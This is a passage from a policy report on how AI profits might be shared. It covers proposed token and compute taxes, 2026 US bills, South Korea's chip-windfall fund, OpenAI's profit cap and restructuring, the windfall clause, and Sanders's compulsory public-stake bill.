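| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic cleaning or delivery for households | Stage 1 |
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | Mainly stage 2 |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly stage 2 |

A token tax belongs in stage 1 only if businesses are exempt. Suppose a law firm can draft a contract with $1,000 worth of AI or $1,010 worth of a junior lawyer's time. A 2 per cent tax on the AI raises its cost to $1,020, so the firm uses the lawyer. The contract then uses $10 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing. If the firm does use AI, its clients pay part of the tax through higher fees and pass it on to their own customers, who may also pay a second token tax. VAT avoids this build-up by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their supplies.

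Many supporters of AI taxes would be glad that the lawyer kept the job. Korinek himself has argued, with Joseph Stiglitz, that a tax on machines that replace workers can steer inventors towards machines that help workers. This is worthwhile when it is costly to compensate workers later through taxes and benefits. But like the new tasks that Acemoglu and Johnson recommend, it would help less once AI could do almost everything better than people. A tax on business use of AI therefore makes the most sense early on, to slow the loss of jobs, and should not be a government's main source of money.

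### American proposals in 2026

The most detailed bill for a token tax, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, includes businesses. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 7 August. Large AI companies would pay a tax on either the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI, whichever tax is higher. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates would start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue while unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure, childcare and care for the elderly.

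If a 3 per cent tax covered all their sales, Anthropic and OpenAI would owe about $4.5 billion a year on their combined revenue of roughly $151 billion. That is $13 for each American, or enough to fund 75,000 jobs at $60,000 a year each. The tax would become a major source of income only if AI sales or tax rates grew enormously. To pay every American $1,000 a year, the government would need to tax $11.3 trillion of annual sales at 3 per cent.

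The rising rate would bring in more money when more people needed work, but the rate would also go up in a recession unrelated to AI. A tax on revenue also ignores costs. A company that spends $97 for every $100 of sales would lose its entire profit to a 3 per cent tax, while a company with large monopoly rents would lose only a small share of its profit.

Open-weight models create another difficulty, because a company can run one on its own computers without buying tokens from a developer. Under the bill described in the Office of Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company would pay the tax instead if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. Tax officials would find it hard to prove that a company had done so. The case would be easy if a company dismissed 100 clerks after installing a model, but a company that doubled its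 business without hiring anyone could deny that it had replaced any workers.

Some technology leaders support taxes of this kind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10 per cent on its token use.

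Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax digital advertising, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI companies. The excess-profits tax comes closest to a tax on economic rent, though a developer that spent all its income on computing would owe nothing under it. The money would go into a fund for workers, which would start with a $30 billion advance from the Treasury. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of previous wages for 26 weeks. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) notes that the bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it in September, and that his office gave no estimate of how much the taxes would raise.

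Senator Elizabeth Warren set out a wider plan in a May opinion article, *Warren for TIME* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). She wants a tax on the energy that data centres use, a wealth tax, and higher taxes on companies and capital gains. The money would help pay for universal health care, free education and a jobs guarantee. She gives no rate for the energy tax, but at one cent per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would owe about $88 million. In Korinek and Lockwood's scheme, the energy tax is a compute tax, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Electricity use is easy to measure but a poor guide to profit, since a company would pay the same tax per kilowatt-hour whether it runs a best-selling model or a failed experiment.

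It is harder to dismiss Warren's complaint that companies now pay payroll tax when they hire people but receive tax breaks when they buy equipment. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 5 per cent to buy chips that will be worthless after a year but bring in $105 million by then, just enough to repay the loan with interest. If the company can deduct the whole cost of the chips at once, its bill for a 21 per cent profits tax falls by $21 million this year. Next year it owes $22.05 million on the income from the chips, less $1.05 million for deducting the interest, which comes to $21 million. In effect, the government has lent it $21 million interest-free for a year.

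Korinek and Lockwood want companies to earn the normal return tax-free, but acknowledge that this combination of deductions can turn the tax into a subsidy. Removing the subsidy would therefore fit their principles better than most new AI taxes. In July, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced a bill to limit the rapid deductions for AI data centres and spend the revenue on a workforce fund. Senator Ron Wyden has also proposed changes to data centre taxes and a new excise tax to help workers displaced by AI.

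### The case against any AI tax

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, opposes taxing AI because he thinks it would slow American development and move it elsewhere. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), he says he would rather have "those decisions being made here" than in China. This is a good objection to taxes on chips, data centres or their electricity, since a company can build its next data centre abroad, but it is much weaker against a tax on what American consumers buy. A Chinese company selling chatbot subscriptions to Americans could owe the same tax as an American one, and an American company would not owe it on sales in Europe.

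Others doubt that AI needs special taxes yet. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, says the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized". He favours reforms that would make sense whether or not those predictions come true. Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center says nobody knows whether AI will be the most disruptive technology since the World Wide Web. Even Sam Altman said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

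Waiting avoids the harm a badly designed tax could do, but it carries a political risk. Drago and Laine argue that if AI replaces most workers, they will have less power to demand a tax afterwards. Amodei gives billionaires a different reason not to wait, warning that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". A government could pass a tax now with a rate that stays at zero until the labour share falls below a fixed level. Companies would know the rules before they invested, and nobody would pay the tax if the labour share never fell that far.

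### South Korea's "citizen dividend"

South Korea has gone further than the United States without creating a new AI tax. Its companies Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips for AI data centres. In the first half of 2026, they reported operating profits of 146.7 trillion and 98.2 trillion won, about $180 billion together (Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*). Ordinary taxes on this boom raised far more money than the government had planned for.

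On 11 May Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, suggested on Facebook that some of this revenue should pay for a "national dividend", which English-language reports also called a "citizen dividend". AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* traces the idea to Norway's oil fund. His list of possible uses included debt repayment, a sovereign wealth fund, larger pensions for the elderly, a basic income for rural areas and accounts to help people retrain for an AI economy, and he did not insist on cash for everyone. The president's office said he was expressing a personal opinion.

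The next day South Korea's main share index fell by as much as 5.1 per cent. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) links the swings to investors' confusion over the proposal, and reports that shares recovered somewhat after Kim Yong-beom explained that he did not want a new windfall tax. The timing makes this link doubtful, because Kim had published the post the night before, yet the index opened 1.7 per cent higher and started to fall only at about ten in the morning. Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* points to other causes, including sales by foreign investors after a long rise, and says the losses grew again in the afternoon. The episode is poor evidence that share prices will fall whenever a government tries to share AI profits.

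The government then chose to save and invest most of the money. On 2 December the National Assembly approved a Future Fund for new industries and regional development. The opposition People Power Party had wanted to repay government debt instead, and as part of the deal the law now allows the fund's surplus to be used for debt repayment, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) puts the fund's expected starting capital at 201.5 trillion won, or about $152 billion. Most of this is "windfall revenue", which the government defines as tax receipts above their long-term trend. This definition stops ministers from treating an exceptional boom as normal income.

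The fund comes to about $2,900 for each of South Korea's 52 million people. If the government followed Norway's rule and spent 3 per cent of it a year, each person would get a little under $90.

By the day of the vote, the ruling party's leader had revived the national dividend under the name "K-Bonus". Kim (2026) reports in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* that household incomes fell by 2.1 per cent after inflation in the third quarter, despite the chip boom. Some analysts suggested paying for the dividend from the fifth of the fund's planned 2027 spending that the government is free to adjust, which would give each person about 150,000 won ($114). Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute replied that the government can make such adjustments only within existing programmes, so parliament would have to approve a supplementary budget.

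The opposition calls the bonus a bid for votes and says it would raise prices just as the central bank is increasing interest rates to curb inflation. A single payment would cost 7.8 trillion won, less than 1 per cent of the 2027 budget, so its effect on prices would probably be small. A permanent dividend would be riskier, because much of the money comes from two companies in an industry prone to sharp booms and slumps. South Korea can collect this revenue only because the chipmakers are based there, and a country that buys its AI from abroad has no such profits to tax.

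## Company promises to share AI profits

A company can promise to share its profits before any government taxes them. OpenAI has made such promises since its early years and replaced the most generous one in 2025, so its record gives some idea of how long these promises last.

### OpenAI's charter and profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The OpenAI Charter of 2018 said the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning an obligation to put humanity's interests before its own. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". But OpenAI named no sum of money and gave nobody outside the company a way to claim a share.

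OpenAI made the first measurable promise in March 2019. It needed billions of dollars for computing but, as a nonprofit, couldn't pay investors a return, so it announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors could receive at most a fixed multiple of what they put in (100 times for first-round investors), and everything above that would belong to the nonprofit.

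As TechCrunch pointed out, someone who invested $10 million would not reach the cap until the investment had returned $1 billion. The investor would keep everything up to that amount, and the nonprofit would get the rest, which would be $4 billion if the investment returned $5 billion.

OpenAI expected to cap later investors' returns at lower multiples. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, it negotiated each cap separately, and Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". But The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a ninefold cap would become a 56-fold cap after ten years, and an investment that grew by less than 20 per cent a year would never reach it. The public's claim on the profits may therefore have been weaker by 2025 than the original announcement suggested.

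### What the 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI later wanted to offer investors ordinary shares, and at first it planned to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes former OpenAI employees, objected in *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's founding documents commit it to benefiting humanity and not "the private gain of any person". OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025. It completed a different restructuring on 28 October, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

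The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists who owned the corporation when the deal closed. The last value in the table follows from the other two.

| Owner | Share of the company | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
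| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

OpenAI's investors now all hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If its cap had been ten times that sum, it could have received about $130 billion. After the restructuring, it owned shares already worth that much, with no limit on later gains. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

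The attorneys general concentrated on safety. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), they required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' money, in decisions about safety and security. The foundation can stop a model's release, and it alone appoints the company's directors.

These powers depend on directors who mostly serve both the foundation and the company. The two boards were identical when the deal closed except for the computer scientist Zico Kolter, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Kolter chairs the safety committee, and the agreement with California requires him to sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI said a second director would also serve only on the foundation's board within a year. The other directors would have to block a profitable model on the foundation's behalf while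 also helping to run the company that wants to sell it.

### The public's claim before and after

The public had only an indirect interest in OpenAI's money, through the nonprofit, which must serve humanity, and no individual ever had a right to any of it. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit was entitled to whatever remained after investors and employees had received their capped returns. The restructuring replaced this with a 26 per cent stake in the company, plus possible extra shares.

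Which claim is worth more depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion and the nonprofit would have received nothing until OpenAI had paid that amount to everyone else.

| Total paid to owners over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
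| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the public does better from the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, and much worse if it becomes far richer than any company in history. Russell's warning is about the second case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. He also quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which recalled a promise by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that "all but a fraction" of the money would go back to the world.

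OpenAI replies that it needed a normal structure to raise capital and attract staff. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of its 2025 investment conditional on a restructuring, which supports this explanation. And 26 per cent of a company that survives is worth more than 90 per cent of one that runs out of money. The need for capital explains why new investors wanted uncapped shares, but it doesn't show that 26 per cent was a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim, or that people who had invested under a cap needed to be released from it.

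The foundation can recover part of what it gave up through a *warrant*, a right to receive more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company's value would have to grow about 17 per cent a year, from $500 billion to over $5 trillion. OpenAI has promised "significant additional equity" in that case but has not published an amount. At the end of 2025, the foundation's rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion, compared with $140.2 billion for the shares it already owned, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

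The foundation also decides what counts as sharing. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), its chair announced that it would begin with $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI. Cheap new cures could help people everywhere, but they would not replace anyone's wages. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. A fund of $167 billion would spend $5 billion a year under Norway's 3 per cent rule. The comparison is harsh because the foundation had held its new shares for only two months. Its grants for 2026 and 2027 will be a better test.

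A comparison published by index.vn found that OpenAI's April 2026 principles contain fewer commitments by the company itself than its 2018 charter, and more suggestions for governments and the rest of the industry.

### The windfall clause

OpenAI's cap was an agreement between the company, its investors and a nonprofit it worked with closely. Once they all wanted to replace it, only the attorneys general could stop them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed a different kind of promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). While enormous profits were still unlikely, an AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of any it later made.

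The clause measures a company's yearly profit against the output of the whole world, so that inflation and ordinary growth don't trigger it. The share given away rises in brackets, as with income tax. This is the illustrative schedule from the 2020 proposal, with dollar amounts for a world output of $120 trillion:

| Part of yearly profit, relative to world output | In dollars | Share given away |
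|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | The first $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $6 trillion in a year, equal to 5 per cent of world output. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $960 billion on the remaining $4.8 trillion. The total is about $971 billion, or 16 per cent of its profit. Shared equally among eight billion people, that is about $120 each.

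Companies with smaller profits would owe very little under the clause. NVIDIA earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate it would earn $261 billion a year, which is above the threshold, and owe $1.4 billion, about half a per cent of its profit. A government worried about the AI industry as it stands in 2026 would gain almost nothing from such a schedule.

The low cost is also why a company might agree to such a promise. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of owing $971 billion in twenty years, the expected cost today is about $3.7 billion at a 5 per cent discount rate. In return, the company might find it easier to recruit idealistic staff and get on with governments. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that American company law would allow directors to sign, because courts give directors wide freedom to make donations that could plausibly help the business.

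A windfall clause would be hard to enforce. If a company signed one with a charity or a trust, the recipient could sue for the money, and a state attorney general might step in to protect a charity's assets. But the company could avoid the clause as it could a profits tax, by recording its income elsewhere or spending it all on computing. It could also try to renegotiate. OpenAI's nonprofit could legally have insisted on the old terms, but nearly all its directors went on to serve on the new company's board. A windfall clause would need a recipient whose directors have no connection with the company and no reason to settle for less. Even then, a court might struggle to collect from a business that earned a twentieth of the world's income.

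No leading AI developer has announced signing a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap was the nearest equivalent, and it ended before OpenAI had made any profit to share.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI next proposed giving the public shares directly. Its 13-page paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", published on 6 April 2026, covers topics from taxation to the length of the working day. It proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give "every citizen—including those not invested in financial markets" a stake in the growth of AI, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

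The fund could buy shares in AI developers and in companies that use their technology, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Buying both is sensible because, if competition keeps the developers' profits low, much of the gain will go to the businesses that use AI. But OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out where the money would come from, and did not commit to contributing. It calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on the paper's web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It had received over 400 responses by June, and offered researchers grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

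Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* relays a Financial Times report from July that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute 5 per cent of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth $42.6 billion, or $125 for each American. If the fund spent 3 per cent of that a year, each person would get less than $4. By the end of the year, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at about $2.45 trillion together. At the same rate, 5 per cent of both companies would pay each American about $11 a year, compared with the $1,200 that Alaskans received in 2026.

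The fund would also be narrower than OpenAI's mission to benefit "all of humanity", because a national fund would pay only Americans.

### The talks with the Trump administration

Altman first suggested a government stake in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. The public heard little about the idea until 2 June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the shares of the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had been pitching his own version to officials for months, and then spoke to Sanders about how their ideas overlapped.

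President Trump endorsed the general idea that week. He said that the public could "essentially become a partner" in the companies, and said of ordinary Americans, "It would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). His administration had already taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM. But no legal mechanism existed for giving citizens shares in AI companies, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part in the talks.

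Trump's cabinet disagreed about who should receive the shares. Semafor reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. If OpenAI's 5 per cent were divided among the roughly 73 million American children, each would get about $580, a useful sum after decades of growth, but a 45-year-old office worker who lost a job to AI would get nothing directly.

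In July the talks were still "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The Decoder added that the plan might need an act of Congress. No other developer had publicly agreed to contribute 5 per cent to the shared fund. By early December, about a year and a half after Altman first raised the idea, neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement.

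### Anthropic's proposals and pledges

Anthropic began with policies for governments. *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025) matched them to the amount of disruption. If AI displaced few workers, governments could pay for training and speed up permits for data centres, which would also help Anthropic. If job losses were larger, they could tax computing or tokens. For the most severe disruption, the paper listed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes and low taxes on business wealth. Anthropic offered these as ideas for research and did not endorse them all.

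Axios reports that Anthropic has since proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts". These accounts could hold shares in many companies, so people would not depend on one developer's success.

Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their own wealth, according to Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match the employees' gifts. For every 1 per cent of Anthropic a founder owns, worth about $12 billion at the end of 2026, the founders' pledge covers about $9.6 billion. These are very large gifts, but the giver chooses the cause and the date, and keeps the shares' votes until then. The seven founders' pledge also doesn't cover the wealth of Anthropic's other shareholders.

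In October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). At a valuation of $1.2 trillion, the gift would be worth $60 billion, more than the stake OpenAI had discussed with the government. How much the public gains will depend on who runs the fund, whom it pays, and whether Anthropic could take the shares back.

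### Whether voluntary offers buy protection

Critics suspect that AI companies are offering a small share of their gains to avoid larger losses. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, suggests that a public fund may be a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". Some readers of OpenAI's April paper told Fortune (2026) that it was cover for "regulatory nihilism". Сизов (2026) reports that the Financial Times' sources said the donation was meant to keep good relations with the administration and limit political damage, which gives the critics' suspicion some support.

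Giving away 5 per cent of a company's shares to avoid a 50 per cent levy makes financial sense if the gift lowers the chance of the levy by more than about ten percentage points. That doesn't prove the company is acting out of self-interest, since the same calculation would apply to a sincere donor. The offer also looked like an attempt to win favour because it was reported in July, days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, but the talks had begun long before the delay.

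A public stake could also protect a company after the deal. Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to restrict a model. The direct effect would be small. If a restriction cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4 billion, compared with a federal budget of around $7 trillion. The political effect could be larger, because millions of people might see the loss in their own accounts and blame the regulator. Quartz reports a related worry from Senator Elizabeth Warren, that a government which owns part of an AI company will be tempted to rescue it if it cannot repay its debts.

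Zuckerman also objects that the fund would be too small to replace lost pay, even if the companies' motives are good. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. If AI eliminated 1 per cent of that pay, replacing it would cost $120 billion a year. The proposed 5 per cent stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are worth about that much in total, so the fund would have to sell all its shares within about a year.

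Supporters of voluntary offers rightly point out that a company's directors and shareholders can transfer shares without waiting for a new statute, and that nobody can sue over property its owners gave away willingly. A small stake given early could also become valuable, as the first deposits in Alaska's fund did. But OpenAI's offer has lost much of its advantage in speed and legal simplicity because it makes the government the recipient, so the plan may need Congress anyway. Anthropic's public benefit fund avoids that problem.

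A legislature can accept a gift from a company and still regulate or tax it. The danger is that the company may attach conditions to the gift, or withdraw its offer when it dislikes a new law. A transfer would be safer if it were irrevocable, if the company had no say in appointing the trustees, and if the government promised nothing about regulation in return. It is also easiest to make before a company sells shares to the public, as OpenAI expects to do in early 2027. If OpenAI had already given away new shares equal to 5 per cent of the new total, a share otherwise worth $100 would be worth $95, and buyers would know that when they decided what to pay.

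## A compulsory public stake in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to take a 50 per cent stake in every large AI company instead of waiting for the companies to offer 5 per cent. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would make the companies hand over shares to a public fund, and a government commission would vote those shares. The bill puts into practice an idea from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that a stake negotiated with willing companies would probably carry no votes, and that a later administration could cancel it without consulting the public.

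### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business, meaning AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment for AI, AI services, and advanced robotics.

The size of a company's models matters only for AI services. To be covered in that category, a company must develop, distribute or sell a model that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take 29 days to do that many. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

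These definitions cover far more than the leading labs. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, lists Dell, IBM, Tesla and the driverless-taxi company Waymo among the firms affected. A maker of warehouse robots with $250 million in sales would lose half its shares, although few people would call its work "systemically important", the bill's term for the activity it taxes. But a bank that replaced 10,000 clerks with AI would owe nothing, because it only buys the technology. The fund would therefore miss any gains that such businesses make from using AI.

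### Splitting AI from other businesses

Sanders wants the public to own half of Google's AI business but not half of its advertising business. The Federal Trade Commission would have to make each company separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days. The AI company could not own, finance or share directors with any other kind of business, or belong to a company that owned one. Read literally, this rule would force Microsoft to give up its 27 per cent stake in OpenAI.

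Ninety days is a very short time to split a company. AT&T took two years to break up after agreeing to do so in 1982, and local and long-distance calls were easier to tell apart than AI and internet search are now. R Street points out that technology companies have built AI into almost all their services. The tax would be due at the deadline even if a company had not finished the split, but it would apply only to the separate AI company, which might not exist by then.

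After the split, Gemini's developer could no longer rely on profits from Alphabet's other businesses, and the bill would make raising money from investors expensive.

### A tax paid in new shares

The company would pay the tax in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue 100 million more and give them to the fund. Someone who owned 10 million shares would keep them all, but their stake would fall from 10 per cent of the company to 5 per cent. If the company was worth $100 billion, each share would fall in value from $1,000 to $500.

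The fund would receive the same mix of share classes that already existed, including any special shares with extra votes, which some founders use to keep control. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes would be left with 30 per cent.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would also make a company give the fund a new share for every share it issued later. Say the company worth $100 billion, now half owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth $10 billion. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the fund's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion. Of the other $55 billion, $10 billion belongs to the new investors and $45 billion to the earlier private owners, who have lost $5 billion even though the data centre is worth what it cost. They would break even only if the investment made the company worth $20 billion more.

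Companies could avoid this cost by reinvesting their profits or borrowing, though more borrowing would make them more likely to go bankrupt in a slump. The rule also covers shares that companies give their staff, so a company that gave an engineer $1 million in shares would have to give the fund another $1 million.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the tax to fall mainly on shareholders, who can best afford it. But many people of ordinary means own shares in AI companies through their pensions. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that eight technology companies make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index that many retirement accounts follow. If the bill halved the value of every share in those eight companies, a $100,000 account that follows the index would lose about $20,000. The real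 loss would be smaller because the tax would not apply to the companies' non-AI businesses. Americans with no savings would lose nothing and receive the same payments as everyone else.

### How large the payments could be

A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* issued by supporters puts the fund's starting value at $7 trillion and its yearly payout at 5 per cent:

$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

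The companies' offers are much smaller. In June, industry sources told Fortune (2026) that a voluntary stake might be between 1 and 5 per cent. A 5 per cent stake in the same companies would be worth $700 billion and pay about $103 a person.

The $7 trillion figure is uncertain. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth only about $1.2 trillion at late-2026 valuations, so most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI divisions of larger companies. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* values half of the top seven AI companies at $2.5 trillion. Nobody can know what Alphabet's AI business is worth until investors can buy it separately.

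| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all covered companies, Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
| Half of the top seven AI companies, Washington Examiner's estimate | $2.5 trillion | $370 |
| Half of Anthropic and OpenAI | $1.2 trillion | $180 |
| 5% of all covered companies, from Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $103 |

The payment would also be unstable. If share prices halved, people who had come to rely on $1,030 would receive about half of it. The bill would do less than Alaska to soften such shocks, because it averages the fund's value over one year instead of five and the fund would own only AI companies. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying of the shares, "We're not buying it. We're getting it", and he is right that taxpayers can't lose money they never spent.

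### Where the cash would come from

The bill does not guarantee a payment. It authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund each year, but Congress would have to pass another law to release the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead. Alaska's legislature has the same freedom and has often used it to cut the dividend.

Even if Congress approved the payments, a fund made up of shares might have no cash to make them. Schena (2026), who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, notes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that AI companies are "cash-hungry, with uncertain prospects". He lists the source of income among the questions the government would have to answer.

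The fund's simplest source of income would be dividends. But private shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half, so companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. That is more than the $660 billion that the five largest American technology firms were on course to invest in 2026. NVIDIA could afford a large dividend. If it paid out all its profit at the latest quarterly rate, the fund would collect about $130 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, could pay little unless they cut their spending on computing.

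The fund could sell shares instead. The bill bars any payment that would force a sale, but it doesn't forbid the commission from choosing to sell. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, objects that sales would gradually use up the public's stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that half of a company is large enough for the fund to sell shares regularly without losing its influence. That is true for a few years, but if the fund sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to 30 per cent after ten years and 18 per cent after twenty. The shares it kept could still be worth more than the original stake if prices rose by more than about 5 per cent a year, but the public would have far fewer votes.

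Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest that the government could borrow against the shares. The government would keep its voting rights, but future taxpayers would owe the debt if the shares fell in value. Sanders's claim that the public can't lose money would then no longer hold.

### How the commission would use its votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members to five-year terms, with the Senate's approval. One would represent workers and another public safety or national security. Three others would be experts in AI, privacy and managing large funds. Members could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving the commission.

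The president would have to choose members from lists drawn up by the leaders of Congress, and could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or wrongdoing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare this independence with that of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. The comparison is a little generous, because the Senate majority leader would supply the names for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three, so a party that controlled both chambers could pick every candidate. No more than four members could belong to one party, but the majority party could still choose which of its opponents to put forward.

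The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as the fund's votes could elect. Sanders told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the public needs "a significant seat at the table", but the fund might be able to fill every seat. Its stake of exactly half the shares would not be a majority, but many shareholders don't vote. If owners of three-fifths of the private shares voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 80 votes. It could then win every seat at companies that fill each one separately with whoever gets the most votes.

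The fund's representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not to maximize profit. Company directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, but the bill would let these directors put the five goals first even when doing so cost shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for it. They might, for example, vote to delay a profitable model that had failed a safety test. They would have less guidance when the goals conflicted, such as when a new robot made a factory safer but put half its workers out of a job.

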